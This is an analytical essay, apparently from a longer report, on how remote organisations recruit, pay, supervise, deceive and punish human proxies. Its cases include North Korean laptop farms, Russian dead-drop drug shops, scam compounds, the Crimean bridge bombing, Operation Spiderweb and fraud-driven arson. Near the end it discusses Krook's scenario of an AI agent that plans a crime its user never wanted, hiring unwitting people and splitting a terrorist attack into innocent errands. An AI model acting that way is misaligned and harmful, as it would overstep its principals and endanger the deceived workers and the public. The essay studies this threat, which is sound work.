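In September 2025, Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, reported that someone calling himself "Syndicate" had tried to recruit him over Signal, without meeting in person. The contact claimed to work for the ransomware group Medusa and offered Tidy 15 percent of any ransom in return for access to his work computer. He later raised the offer to 25 percent and promised a deposit of half a bitcoin, worth about $55,000.

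Tidy had spoken to a senior editor and was playing along. When he stalled, the criminals flooded his phone with requests to approve a login to his BBC account. He alerted the BBC's security team, which cut off his access as a precaution, and the contact eventually deleted the Signal account. The criminals chose their target poorly, apparently believing that a cybercrime reporter had high-level access to the BBC's systems, but they lost nothing by the attempt, which required no travel and led to no arrests.

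The approach that worked was by far the cheapest. C&M Software is a Brazilian company that connects smaller banks and payment firms to the central bank's payment system. João Nazareno Roque, an IT worker there, told police that a man who already knew about his job approached him as he left a bar in São Paulo in March 2025. Roque sold his login for 5,000 reais and then received another 10,000 for entering commands into the system, about $2,700 in total.

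On 30 June thieves used this access to take money from several of the company's clients. One of them, BMP, lost 541 million reais, or roughly $100 million. Roque had told nobody about the approach, and police arrested him only after the money was gone. The theft shows how much an insider can help thieves steal, although it was not a ransomware attack. The thieves also had the usual trouble finding safe accounts, and the authorities froze 270 million reais in one that had received part of the money.

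Three cases cannot show how often such offers succeed. An employee who turns down a bribe has a good reason to report it, so refusals may be easier to find here than acceptances, unlike in most of the evidence about proxies. Tidy's contact claimed that the group had already made deals with insiders at a British healthcare company and an American emergency services provider. Criminals who want to seem reliable would claim this even if it were false, but if it was true, those insiders were unlikely to disclose it.

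The size of the offer also seems to matter less than who receives it. The Tesla employee refused more than 350 times what Roque accepted. Whoever chose Roque knew where he worked and where to find him, and presumably had some reason to think he would listen. Such things are easier to learn in the same city. Only one of the three approaches was made entirely online, and it was the one aimed at the wrong person.

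### What this labour costs

The best evidence on pay comes from the Japanese middleman, whose account the court accepted. He said that the ringleader normally left 30 percent of the takings for the people who made the withdrawals and those who managed them. This time the ringleader left only 15 percent, with nothing for the middleman, as a penalty for the failed plan in April. The middleman decided to tell those below him that the rate was 12.5 percent and keep the difference.

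At that rate, a withdrawal of ¥100,000 left ¥12,500, or about $115, for everyone below the middleman to share. That seems very little for a crime that could send them to prison. The ringleader's normal rate of 30 percent was considerably higher, but it had to cover several layers of people, each of whom could take a cut before the money reached the bottom.

Proxies can also take far more than their cut. The organiser in Chiba said robbers had attacked him outside the hotel where he was supposed to deliver the cash, and part of it never arrived. The middleman had to answer for the loss, and later heard that his own superiors had been involved in the robbery. Defence lawyers alleged that one witness had taken and used some of the forged cards for himself.

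Both the Japanese ring and Findikoglu tried to prevent this by tracking the withdrawals by computer. One accomplice remembered the ringleader saying they could see how much had come out of each machine, so any theft would be discovered later. But computer records could not keep cash from being stolen on the street or show who was lying about a robbery. For that, the ring needed people it could question in person. Several witnesses changed their stories in court, apparently because they feared the gangsters.

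Besides paying people their cuts, fraudsters have to keep replacing lost accounts and workers, even when their business is not growing. A frozen mule account is worthless, and networks abandon a reshipper after about a month. Most replacements take only an advert and a few messages. Losses are more expensive when the proxy is hard to replace, such as an account holder who can receive $6 million without alarming a bank, or a crew leader who can be trusted with a city's worth of cash.

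Theft has one financial advantage over sabotage and murder because a thief can pay proxies out of the money they bring in. A warehouse fire earns nothing, so whoever orders it needs money from somewhere else. Findikoglu set crews to work in 24 countries without needing $40 million or even a payroll. In theory, a remote principal could start with almost no money if it had something to steal and people who would hand over its share.

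The second condition is harder to meet from a distance. The Japanese middleman agreed to recruit dozens of people without official pay because a man he believed to be a gangster told him he owed it to him. Someone the middleman knew only by a username would probably have had to pay him, and might never have received the cash.

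## Can a remote organisation keep premises and a workforce running?

The Japanese gang needed its recruits for only a few hours, and most of the other schemes described so far also required only one act or a short series of acts. Keeping an operation running for years is harder, because somebody has to look after the premises every day, the principal has to keep paying and replacing workers, and police have more time to notice.

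At least three kinds of remote organisation have kept premises and a workforce running. North Korea keeps company laptops running in American homes, Russian-language drug shops employ couriers they never meet, and fraud groups hold workers in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. They needed very different amounts of local presence.

### Laptops in other people's homes

North Korea gets round sanctions by having thousands of IT workers take remote jobs at Western companies under false identities. *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* (Gerut, 2025) cites UN estimates that the scheme earns up to $600 million a year. The workers can write code from anywhere, but an American employer usually sends a new employee a laptop and expects it to connect from an American address. So the workers pay somebody in the United States to receive the laptop and keep it online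 while they control it from abroad. Investigators call a home that hosts such machines a laptop farm.

Christina Chapman ran one of the largest known laptop farms from her house in Arizona. WYSU's *Arizona woman to serve 8 years for identity theft scheme* (2025) reports that an unknown person contacted her on LinkedIn in 2020 and asked her to "be the U.S. face" of a company. Over the next three years she helped the workers get jobs at 309 American companies, using 68 stolen identities, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). She received their wages in her bank accounts and sent the money on. She also posted 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

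When agents searched the house in October 2023, they seized more than 90 laptops. Chapman had labelled each one with the company that owned it and the identity its user had stolen. Gerut adds that Chapman at one point became so busy that she hired two assistants. Dylan Earl, the drug dealer who arranged the Leyton warehouse fire, also recruited others, so in both cases the principal had to find only one willing person online. But Earl's group lasted only three weeks after its first attack, while Chapman's laptop farm ran for about three years.

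Nothing in the prosecutors' account suggests that anyone from North Korea met Chapman, so the American end of the scheme appears to have been fully remote. But in another network, Kejia Wang of New Jersey travelled to China twice in 2023 to discuss the work in person with people there, including a former classmate he knew was North Korean, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. He then managed at least five other Americans, who kept hundreds of company computers in their homes. Someone working through this network accessed a Californian defence contractor's files and took export-controlled technical data.

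The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes how Erick Prince in New York and Matthew Knoot in Nashville hosted laptops on a smaller scale. The table compares the four cases using prosecutors' figures.

| Case | Duration | US companies | Income from the scheme | Paid to people in the US | Prison sentence |
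|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | About 3 years | 309 | $17.1 million | $176,850 | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 3 years | Over 100 | Over $5 million | Nearly $700,000, among six people | 108 and 92 months |
| Prince | About 4 years | Over 64 | Over $943,000 | $89,000 | 18 months |
| Knoot | About 1 year | At least 4 | Over $250,000 | $15,100 | 18 months |

Chapman's farm earned more than three times as much as the Wang network, so a profitable operation evidently did not require a classmate or two trips to China. It was also much cheaper for North Korea, since Chapman received about 1 percent of the income, while the six Americans in the Wang case received about 14 percent. Chapman charged fees, which may explain why her pay did not keep up with the salaries passing through her accounts.

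A host who quit after a week or sold the first laptop would probably never appear in a court case, so the average farm may not last nearly as long as the table implies. Even so, some farms lasted several years, far longer than any of the sabotage cells.

North Korean IT workers can rent laptop farms online through a broker who hires the hosts. Oleksandr Didenko, a broker in Kyiv, ran a website where overseas IT workers could buy or rent identities, and he paid people in Virginia, Tennessee and California to host computers. According to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*, he managed as many as 871 identities and helped run at least three farms. His clients got jobs at 40 American companies. Polish authorities arrested Didenko in 2024, and in February 2026 an American judge sentenced him to 60 months in prison.

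### What the hosts heard, and what they now do

Chapman told the FBI that she had no idea North Korea was involved. Her lawyers said that she did not understand at first how serious or illegal the work was. They said that once she realised something was wrong, she carried on because she needed money for her mother's cancer treatment. Prosecutors were more sceptical of her claimed ignorance and pointed out that she had deleted about ten Skype conversations with the workers when she learned of the search.

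Other hosts have heard more detailed stories. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) warns that the workers often pose as Chinese or other East Asian people who need a temporary presence in the United States, or as Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. They support these claims with invented companies and official-looking documents. They advertise the work on ordinary job boards as small freelance tasks and look for Americans with money problems, who they think are more likely to comply without asking questions.

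The tasks have become more varied as employers have tightened their checks. Americans now appear on camera in interviews and meetings, lend out their social media accounts, and take drug tests or give fingerprints for jobs that someone else will do. Court Watch describes a nail technician in Maryland named Vong, who presented his identification to get hired as a software engineer, after which a man in China did the job. Vong normally earned about $30,000 a year, but in 2022 his income rose to over $400,000 because, on paper, he had 15 other salaries from IT firms and government contractors.

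Checks still make it harder to get hired at some employers. Chapman's contacts also tried to get work at two US government agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Federal Protective Service, and generally failed.

A host could easily cheat the workers, since he has the laptop and sometimes the wages. North Korea can't use police to stop him in the United States, but it can hire people to threaten him. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) quotes the FBI as saying that the workers have paid Americans to turn up at companies and at the homes of laptop hosts to intimidate them. How often this happens is unknown.

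The FBI finds that the workers now use more farms with fewer laptops in each, so that a police raid on one does less damage. Raids in Texas in September 2026 fit this description. Officers targeted more than 40 homes and seized 187 laptops and other devices, fewer than five per home, compared with more than 90 in Chapman's house. Using more farms means that North Korea has to find and manage many more people. Researchers expected the disruption from the Texas raids to be short-lived, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*.

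In October 2026 prosecutors announced charges against 14 people over a scheme that they say earned more than $3 million from about 70 companies. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) describes the raided Texas laptop farms as part of the scheme, but the Justice Department did not answer when Greig's outlet asked whether the raids and the charges were linked. Prosecutors accuse two Americans of hosting laptops and helping with false documents at various times from 2019 to 2026, so if the charges are right, the scheme lasted about seven years.

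### Who watches the IT workers?

The IT workers, who make up the other half of the workforce, are under much closer control than the laptop hosts. Many live in groups of four or five in China or Russia, according to Fortune. Greig (2026) reports in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* that the US Treasury has accused Kim Ki Hyok, a North Korean, of leading a delegation of such workers in Russia and making sure they meet earnings targets. Most IT workers also have to record their screens so that somebody can follow what they do each day.

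North Korea has a good reason to watch these programmers. The FBI estimates that the North Korean government takes 85 to 90 percent of what they earn. A programmer who can hold several American jobs at once would be much better off keeping the salaries, so a message on Telegram would not be enough to make him hand them over.

By the definitions used here, the scheme is therefore staffed where the programmers live and mostly fully remote or brokered where the laptops are. This distinction is becoming less clear because, the FBI reports, the North Koreans increasingly get a job and then pay freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do it. An American then hosts the laptop, a freelancer does the work, and the North Korean only coordinates them.

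### Couriers who never meet their employer

Hydra, the Russian-language market used by the drug shop linked to the killing of Yevgenia Shishkina, depended on a much larger remote workforce. Sellers on most Western drug markets mail the goods, but on Hydra and its successors a courier hides small packages around a city and sends the shop photographs and coordinates. The customer pays in cryptocurrency, receives the location and collects the package. The courier does not know the customer or the shop's owner, who often does not know the courier's identity either.

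The most detailed account is *Breaking Klad* (Daly and Shortis, 2024), which draws on interviews with couriers, shop owners and other people in the trade, and on payment data from TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency. It reports that Hydra had 17 million customers and at least 4,500 active shops by the time police closed it in April 2022, and that the shops employed tens of thousands of couriers and online staff. Hydra had handled more than $5 billion in illegal cryptocurrency payments since 2015. A separate study found adverts for more than 417,000 hidden packages across Russia in April 2020, over 78,000 of them in greater Moscow.

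The number of couriers is much less certain than the number of packages. A former courier told Daly and Shortis that he could place 10 to 15 packages a day. At that rate, about 900 to 1,400 people working every day could have hidden 417,000 packages in a month. If Hydra really had tens of thousands of couriers, most must have worked only occasionally or briefly. Either way, Hydra's workforce was far larger than the crews that emptied cash machines for Ercan Findikoglu, and it worked all year round.

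Shops advertise for couriers on the markets, on Telegram and sometimes with graffiti. Many recruits have been customers. A lawyer who defends couriers said most are aged 18 to 25 and want money for things like drugs, debts, a phone or a place of their own. The Block (2021) quotes one advert on Hydra that asked for computer skills, the ability to write clearly, a cool head and no "unhealthy habits".

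A drug shop that never meets its courier has to guard against him disappearing with the drugs. Most shops ask for a deposit before they hand anything over, so that the courier has something to lose. Couriers who cannot afford a deposit may send a photograph of their identity documents instead, which lets the shop find them. Russia's recruiters on Telegram also asked for identity documents, but OCCRP found that they did not check the documents. These recruiters did not trust anyone with valuable goods.

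Shops also limit how much they can lose to one person. New couriers handle small amounts, and reliable ones get more. The people who look after large stocks are often former couriers, and they have to pay large deposits. In this way a shop can turn strangers into more trusted staff without meeting them, although it takes months and many recruits will not last that long.

Pay is good by Russian standards. The former courier got 800 to 1,000 rubles ($8.50 to $10.70) per package and said he could earn about 50,000 rubles ($535) a week, more than twice the average wage. Daly and Shortis say adverts usually exaggerate couriers' earnings, and his weekly figure assumes steady work. But couriers evidently get paid often enough to keep working, unlike the reshippers whom fraudsters drop before their first payday.

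Customers do much of the supervision. They complain if a package is missing, and their reviews show the shop which couriers are careless. A courier in Kyrgyzstan said the shop deducted the value of a missing package from his salary. Schneier on Security's *The Evolution of Darknets* (2019) describes how some sellers also test their couriers by sending one to collect a package that another has hidden and check its contents. Hydra added training courses, ratings and a procedure for settling disputes, according to Vital City's *A Narcotics Everything Store*.

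A seller who joined Hydra got customers, an escrow service and a pool of people who already knew what a courier did. One owner told Daly and Shortis that she had opened her shop with 100,000 rubles, or about $1,000, and employed an operator, a wholesaler, a chemist and six couriers. Another said he was in Geneva running a business with 300 employees, which used couriers in Russia to sell mainly weapons and also mephedrone, a synthetic stimulant. Anonymous criminals may exaggerate their success, but if he was telling the truth, he was running a large physical business from more than 2,000 kilometres away.

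### Theft, arrests and beatings

Shops run this way constantly lose workers. The owner of a smaller one, with 40 couriers in two cities, said that only one of the people who had worked for him a year earlier was still there. When a courier vanished, he could not tell whether the person had overdosed, stolen the drugs or been arrested. He still took in 80 to 90 million rubles a year, about $850,000 to $960,000, because he could replace couriers faster than he lost them.

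Theft is common enough that shops pay people to punish it. Russians call these enforcers "sportsmen", after the boxers and judo fighters who worked for gangs in the 1980s and 1990s. The enforcers advertise online and attack couriers who steal, get too many bad reviews or try to quit. Some couriers handed over identity documents, which shops use to find them. The attackers film the beating, and the video goes up on Telegram as a warning to others, often with an apology from the victim.

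The people who order these beatings can stay as remote from them as they are from the deliveries. One shop operator said he helped track down couriers who had cheated the shop, but did not know exactly what the sportsmen did to them because that was someone else's responsibility. Ordering beatings this way may work better than Besa Mafia's fake contract killings because a shop orders them repeatedly, so an enforcer who wants more work has a reason to carry them out. A video also gives the shop some proof that the beating took place.

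Fear does not stop everyone from stealing. A former operator for a Moscow shop admitted that he had secretly taken a cut of its Bitcoin payments. He left unharmed, though he was accused of scamming money. Strangers known as "seagulls" also follow couriers or search likely spots and take what they find.

Couriers also bear most of the legal risk. They spend hours outdoors carrying drugs, and courts often give them long sentences. Criminal cases involving mephedrone in Moscow rose from 690 in 2020 to 1,940 in 2023, though these also include buyers and other defendants. Daly and Shortis's interviewees said that Russian police can meet their targets by arresting the most visible workers and have little incentive to go after the owners. One shop bribed police to release an especially efficient courier, and presumably someone had to arrange this locally.

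The dead-drop trade has spread to several of Russia's neighbours but is still marginal in most Western countries. Daly and Shortis say it grew first in Russia partly because the postal system is slow and closely watched, drug laws are harsh and same-day delivery is easy. It must also have helped that the police rarely reach the owners. A remote employer could not assume the same results in a country with more determined police.

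### What happened after Hydra closed

In April 2022 German police, working with American agencies, seized Hydra's servers and €23 million in Bitcoin. Hydra had accounted for about 80 percent of the money going to drug and other illegal markets on the dark web. A week later, Russian police arrested Dmitry Pavlov, whom American prosecutors accused of administering the servers.

The trade recovered within two years. Four main markets, Mega, Kraken, Blacksprut and OMG! OMG!, replaced Hydra, and former Hydra staff are believed to run Kraken. Daly and Shortis counted more than 5,000 shops on Kraken and Mega alone. TRM Labs estimates that Russian markets received about $1.5 billion in 2023, compared with an estimate of $1.7 billion for Hydra in 2021. The two figures may not be fully comparable, but they are close enough to make a lasting collapse unlikely.

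The police had seized the platform, but the shops, drug stocks and couriers were still there. A shop owner interviewed by Daly and Shortis moved his business from Hydra to Telegram and then to Kraken. The workers are dispersed, which makes them hard to supervise but also makes the workforce hard to shut down, because police could not find more than a few of them in any one building.

### Scam compounds, where the workers cannot leave

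The scam compounds of Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos are the opposite in this respect. Their workers reach victims around the world through social media and dating apps, typically building a friendship or romance before promoting a fake investment. The victims never see the compound, where hundreds or thousands of people may live and work.

In 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be trapped in compounds and forced to carry out online scams. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that victims in East and Southeast Asia lost between $18 billion and $37 billion to scams that year. Both estimates are rough, because nobody can count the people inside guarded compounds, and some of them went there willingly.

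Recruitment often happens online. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese actor Wang Xing flew to Thailand for what he thought was a casting call and ended up in a compound in Myanmar. Organisers can bring a worker to the region with a fake job offer, but they then rely on drivers, guards and fences. Former workers describe confiscated passports, beatings, and ransom demands to their families.

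The compounds also need protection, because sites this large are impossible to hide. Along Myanmar's border with Thailand, armed groups have controlled the land and taken a share of the money. In the Kokang region, near China, local families with their own militias ran the trade until rival armed groups attacked in late 2023 and drove them out. China later tried many members of these families and in January 2026 executed 11 people linked to one family, the Mings.

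In October 2025, American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of the Prince Group, a conglomerate with interests in property and banking. They accuse him of running at least ten compounds in Cambodia that used forced labour, and of bribing officials to keep the police away. He had been an adviser to Cambodia's prime minister. The prosecutors moved to confiscate about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth around $15 billion, in the largest forfeiture case the US Justice Department had brought. The Prince Group denied the accusations. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China. Over the following weeks, thousands of workers left or escaped from compounds around Cambodia.

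According to the indictment, Chen kept records of individual compounds and discussed the beating of workers with subordinates, both of which a chairman can do by phone. But he needed managers and guards to carry out his instructions, and officials who ignored the compounds. At two sites mentioned in the indictment, 1,250 phones controlled 76,000 social media accounts, so software was already doing some of the work, but the operation still needed a building full of people.

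Cutting off compounds' supplies has had mixed results. In February 2025, Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet service to parts of the Myanmar border, and militias there released about 7,000 people. But many compounds kept operating with generators and satellite internet. That October, Myanmar's army raided KK Park, one of the best-known compounds, and found more than 2,000 people inside. SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink satellite terminals near suspected compounds in Myanmar.

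### What stayed remote and what did not

| Function | Laptop farms | Drug shops | Scam compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding workers | LinkedIn and job boards | Markets, Telegram and graffiti | Often fake job offers online |
| Premises | The host's own home | Workers' homes and rented garages | Large guarded buildings |
| Checking the work | Direct use of the laptop | Photographs, reviews and spot checks | Supervisors on site |
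| Punishment | Hired people making threats | Lower pay and hired attackers | Guards |
| Dealing with police | Small, scattered sites | Anonymous owners, replaceable couriers | Armed groups and officials |

All three organisations could recruit strangers, give instructions and move money from a distance. Premises were easiest to obtain where the work fitted into an ordinary home, because a host or courier already had one and the neighbours had no reason to be suspicious. An organisation can't rent a compound for several thousand people as discreetly.

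Pay probably explains more of the difference than distance does. Chapman and the couriers could quit at any time, at least in principle, but kept working because they expected to earn less elsewhere. Most of the IT workers' earnings go to their government, and trafficked scam workers may earn nothing. In both cases, the organisers watch the workers in person. Three cases are too few to prove that pay is the reason, and North Korea would have political motives for watching its citizens abroad even if it let them keep more of the money.

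How much each worker can steal also matters. A drug shop survives theft because it gives new couriers only a small stock and requires a large deposit from anyone who handles more. As far as the court records show, Chapman handled millions of dollars in wages without a comparable safeguard, so North Korea took a much greater risk with her. The arrangement worked for three years. Other hosts may have been less reliable, which would help explain why the North Korean workers started paying people to visit the hosts.

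Violence did not always require a permanent presence either. A shop can hire someone online for one evening to beat up a courier, much as Foxtrot hires teenagers for a single shooting. But confining workers requires guards on every shift for as long as the workers are there, and someone the guards obey.

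## How much do the people who do the work need to know?

Christina Chapman's laptop farm could run whether or not she knew it served North Korea. Saboteurs and hired gunmen at least know they are committing a crime. A remote actor who hires people without letting them know what they are involved in doesn't have to pay them for taking a risk, but he has to stop them from finding out, and they can't help him much when something goes wrong.

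### An errand and a prank

In 2024, fraudsters sent Loletha Hall, a 61-year-old Uber driver, to the Ohio home of an elderly man, William Brock, who shot her dead. CBS News' *Uber driver shot and killed by 81-year-old Ohio man* reports that she thought she was picking up a package. Brock mistook her for one of the fraudsters, who had phoned that morning and threatened to kill him and his family unless he paid $12,000, according to Court TV's *Man sentenced for killing Uber driver sent to his home by scammers*. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 21 years to life, Law&Crime reports.

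Fraudsters can hire a ride-hailing driver as a courier cheaply and quickly, and the driver has no reason to refuse. But Hall did not know that anyone had threatened Brock, so she could not reassure him or see how dangerous the visit was. A courier who knew about the fraud would have had good reason to stay in the car.

The two women who killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, also believed they were doing something harmless. In February 2017 they smeared VX, a nerve agent, on his face at Kuala Lumpur's airport, and he died soon afterwards. Both said they thought they were filming a prank for a hidden-camera show. They had played similar pranks on strangers before, so this one would not have seemed unusual.

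The deception gave North Korea two people who would walk up to the target in a crowded terminal, which few hired killers would agree to do. But the operation was not remote. According to Malaysian prosecutors, North Korean men trained the women, were at the airport that morning and left the country the same day. Somebody also had to bring the poison and make sure the women approached the right man.

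### Ordinary freight

Ukraine's security service, the SBU, has twice used unsuspecting lorry drivers for attacks on a much larger scale. On 8 October 2022 a bomb in a lorry exploded on the bridge between Russia and occupied Crimea, killing the driver, Mahir Yusubov, and four people in a nearby car. Mediazona's *Worked too well together* (2025) describes how the explosives travelled from Odesa through Bulgaria, Georgia and Armenia, hidden in rolls of plastic film. Another driver took the rolls to a warehouse in southern Russia. The next morning Yusubov collected them for the last leg, a job he had found on an online freight exchange, according to The Insider.

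In November 2025 a Russian court sentenced eight people to life in prison for the attack. Seven had helped to arrange, store or move the cargo. The eighth worked with a service that rented out phone numbers, one of which the supposed recipient had used to register on Telegram. All eight denied knowing about the bomb. Prosecutors argued that the defendants had worked together too smoothly not to have known.

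That is a weak argument, because freight companies that know nothing about each other's customers pass on cargo every day. Two of the eight also behaved in ways that are hard to explain if they knew. Oleg Antipov, whose company had ordered the final leg, contacted the FSB himself when he heard about the explosion. Roman Solomko, a farmer accused of helping with the shipment, stayed in a hotel near the FSB's Crimean headquarters until his arrest.

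Vasyl Malyuk, then head of the SBU, had said publicly that his service used many people without their knowledge. He might have said this to protect knowing helpers, but the two men's behaviour supports him. Meduza's *Head of Ukraine’s Security Service details how agency carried out Crimean Bridge* (2023) quotes him as calling them "average Russian smugglers". If some of them suspected they were getting round customs rules, that may have suited the SBU better than complete innocence, because people who think they are committing a minor offence have a reason not to look closely at the cargo.

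Malyuk said that he and two trusted employees developed the plan and carried it out. But they had the resources of an intelligence service, which could supply a bomb he compared to 21 tonnes of TNT and, by his account, disable Russian jamming equipment.

The SBU's attack on Russian airbases on 1 June 2025, Operation Spiderweb, took even more preparation. Drones flew out of lorries parked near four bases. Ukraine said they damaged 41 aircraft, and NATO estimated that they destroyed 10 to 13. Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that planning took 18 months and relied on a Ukrainian couple, Artem and Kateryna Tymofeyev, who had been living in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The SBU vetted them in Ukraine with polygraph tests. They then went back to set up front companies, rent warehouses, buy lorries and hire drivers.

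The five drivers, all from Chelyabinsk, thought they were delivering prefabricated houses. The SBU had secretly checked that none of them had links to Russia's security services. UNITED24 Media, quoting the Journal, reports that the SBU wanted men who were "reliable but not inquisitive". Mediazona's *Caught in the web* (2025) reports that two of the drivers had spent two months repairing the lorries beforehand, for about $600 a month. The SBU had to run something close to a real haulage company to make the job look ordinary.

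The operation also had the usual problems of a haulage company. Malyuk told an interviewer that drivers kept disappearing, especially around the May holidays, which delayed the operation by about a month, according to UNITED24 Media. Lorries also broke down. When one driver, Mikhail Ryumin, phoned his employer for repair money, the employer said he was in China and could not come. Ryumin was so angry that he told his wife he would look for other work.

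Another driver discovered the drones after the roof of his cabin moved, and he phoned Artem Tymofeyev in shock. Malyuk helped invent an explanation within minutes, and Tymofeyev told the driver that the drones were for monitoring wildlife. The driver believed him, accepted a bonus and repaired the roof. The SBU was lucky that the explosives were out of sight. It probably also helped that the explanation came from an employer with an office and a payroll, since a driver who knew his boss only by a username might well have phoned the police.

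The fifth lorry never reached its target. Its cargo caught fire and exploded in the Russian Far East, killing the driver, Vasily Pytikov. A video shows a man carrying something red into the smoking trailer just before a blast. A former colleague who recognised Pytikov wondered whether it was a fire extinguisher. If so, Pytikov died trying to save what he thought was a load of houses. If he had known what was inside, he would have run from the fire, but he would probably also have refused the job.

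The other drivers found out when the drones took off. Ryumin phoned his wife, who told him to call the police, and a local channel reported that truckers at a rest stop in Siberia threw stones at the drones. By then it was too late to stop the attack, because pilots were flying the drones remotely and needed nothing more from the drivers. An attacker who hires someone only to deliver a weapon doesn't need him to be willing to use it, and has to deceive him only until he has parked.

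### Fires to help the police

In Russia, phone fraudsters have persuaded people to commit arson by giving them a false reason for it. The callers pose as police or security officers and usually begin by stealing the victim's savings. They then say a fire at a bank or an army enlistment office would help catch the thieves. The victims know they are starting a fire, but they think they are doing it for the state.

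Mediazona's *The police are already looking for you. I’m a scammer* (2025) counted 187 such attacks from the start of the full-scale invasion to the end of 2024 and compared them with attacks by opponents of the war.

| Year | Attacks arranged by fraudsters | Anti-war attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 | 71 |
| 2023 | 89 | 21 |
| 2024 | 92 | 1 |

Sixty-five of the attacks in 2024 took place within two weeks in December. The Interior Ministry recorded a similar number, 55 crimes between 18 and 26 December, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Police Arrest 44 Amid Wave of Arson Attacks* (2024). Mediazona also found that people poured dye into ballot boxes or set fire to voting booths in at least 47 attacks on polling stations during the March 2024 presidential election.

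The false story let the callers use people who would have been unlikely to work for Ukraine knowingly. None of the convicted arsonists had a clear anti-war position, and character references described some of them as patriots who supported the president. Ekaterina Babaeva, who attacked an enlistment office with her 17-year-old son, had another son fighting in Ukraine. She streamed the attack live to the callers because she believed it was part of an FSB operation.

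Keeping someone convinced takes a lot of work, however. One 82-year-old woman in Perm spoke to the callers 155 times in nine days. Callers usually stay in contact until the fire starts, apparently in case the victim has second thoughts. Most people who lose money to them break off contact before anyone mentions a fire. Others refuse. Vladimir Vaitzel found the story unconvincing and said no, but gave in after the caller threatened his family. He was as much a coerced proxy as a deceived one.

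Meduza's *Arson by proxy* (2023) found at least 16 early arson attempts, almost all of them unsuccessful. Zhumagul Kurbanova, a 66-year-old in St Petersburg, was so nervous at the door of an enlistment office that she dropped her bottle. She set fire to the spilled liquid and went home expecting thanks. Police arrested her that night. People who think they are working for the police have no reason to hide, so they are easy to catch. An arrest puts the callers at little risk because the arsonist knows them only as voices on the phone.

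Nobody has established who decided to turn fraud victims into arsonists. Journalists had found fraudulent call centres in Ukraine before the invasion. Russian prosecutors say organisations connected with the government in Kyiv finance the callers, while the Ukrainian authorities publicly distance themselves from the campaign.

Ukraine faces a similar campaign, in which handlers mostly offer money. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) counts 497 people in *SSU and National Police identified 497 persons* who set fire to soldiers' vehicles and railway facilities or planted explosives, mostly since 2024. Such recruits generally know they are committing sabotage, but a handler can still deceive them about what will happen to them. In March 2025 a bomb killed a 17-year-old in Ivano-Frankivsk and badly injured a 15-year-old. The SBU said Russian handlers had recruited the boys over Telegram and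 set off the bomb remotely while the boys were carrying it.

If that is right, the boys knew almost everything about the job except that their handler was prepared to kill them. Killing them spares him from paying them or worrying about what they might tell the police. The method works only while recruits have not heard what happened to others, and the SBU has an interest in telling them.

### Who is guilty when the proxy doesn't know?

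Under English law, a person who deceives an innocent agent into carrying out a crime is guilty of that crime, as in the case of the poisoned apple. Krook applies this principle to people an AI agent hires and concludes that their guilt would depend on what they knew. Someone who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking about it might still be guilty.

A driver who thinks he is delivering houses is clearly an innocent agent, but Babaeva is not, because she knew she was attacking a building with fire and was wrong only about the reason. Russian judges have treated people like her as deliberate criminals. In 11 of the 45 published verdicts that Mediazona analysed, the court found both that the callers had deceived the defendant and that the defendant had conspired with them. Most of the defendants whose sentences are known avoided prison, but Babaeva, whom prosecutors charged with terrorism,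 received 13 years.

Russia's Investigative Committee has warned that all accomplices in such attacks face criminal liability, even if they were coerced, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Pounds of flesh* (2025) objected that investigators in the bridge case had put people who had never met into a single group, and that a driver cannot bear the same responsibility as the mastermind of an attack. Москва 24's *Военный суд утвердил пожизненные сроки осужденным за теракт на Керченском мосту* (2026) reports that a military court upheld all eight life sentences in September 2026.

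That same month, a Moscow court released the four surviving Spiderweb drivers from pre-trial detention. Mediazona's *Free but not quite yet* (2026) explains that the Prosecutor General's Office had refused to approve their indictment because there was too little evidence. The drivers had spent more than 15 months in custody and have to stay in Moscow because the case is still open.

Malaysia initially charged both women in the Kim Jong-nam case with murder. In 2019 prosecutors dropped the charge against one of them and accepted a guilty plea to a lesser offence from the other, and both went home. A distant organiser can be guilty under the innocent agent principle, but the courts may be unable to try him, as with the North Koreans who had allegedly deceived the women. Krook points out that the law does not regard an AI system as capable of a guilty mind, so if one planned a crime that its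 user never wanted and hired people who knew nothing about it, there might be nobody to convict.

Severe sentences also do little against this method. They may deter someone who is considering burning a warehouse for money, but they cannot deter a driver who does not know he is doing anything illegal.

### What dividing a task gains and costs

Krook imagines an AI agent that splits a terrorist attack into errands for different people, such as renting storage space and buying tickets to a sporting event. Each errand is legal, and a person doing only one would have no grounds to refuse. The bridge attack suggests that this part of the scenario is realistic, since a series of businesspeople and drivers moved a bomb across several borders, apparently without any of them knowing what it was.

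Keeping workers ignorant of a job's purpose stops them from using their own judgement to get it done. The man who burned a railway relay cabinet in Ukraine for $100 could choose the cabinet himself because he knew what the customer wanted. Ryumin and Pytikov did not know which delays mattered or which faults were dangerous. They could only phone their employer, so someone who knew the plan had to be available to answer. More errands also mean more handovers, and one proxy who goes missing can delay everyone else.

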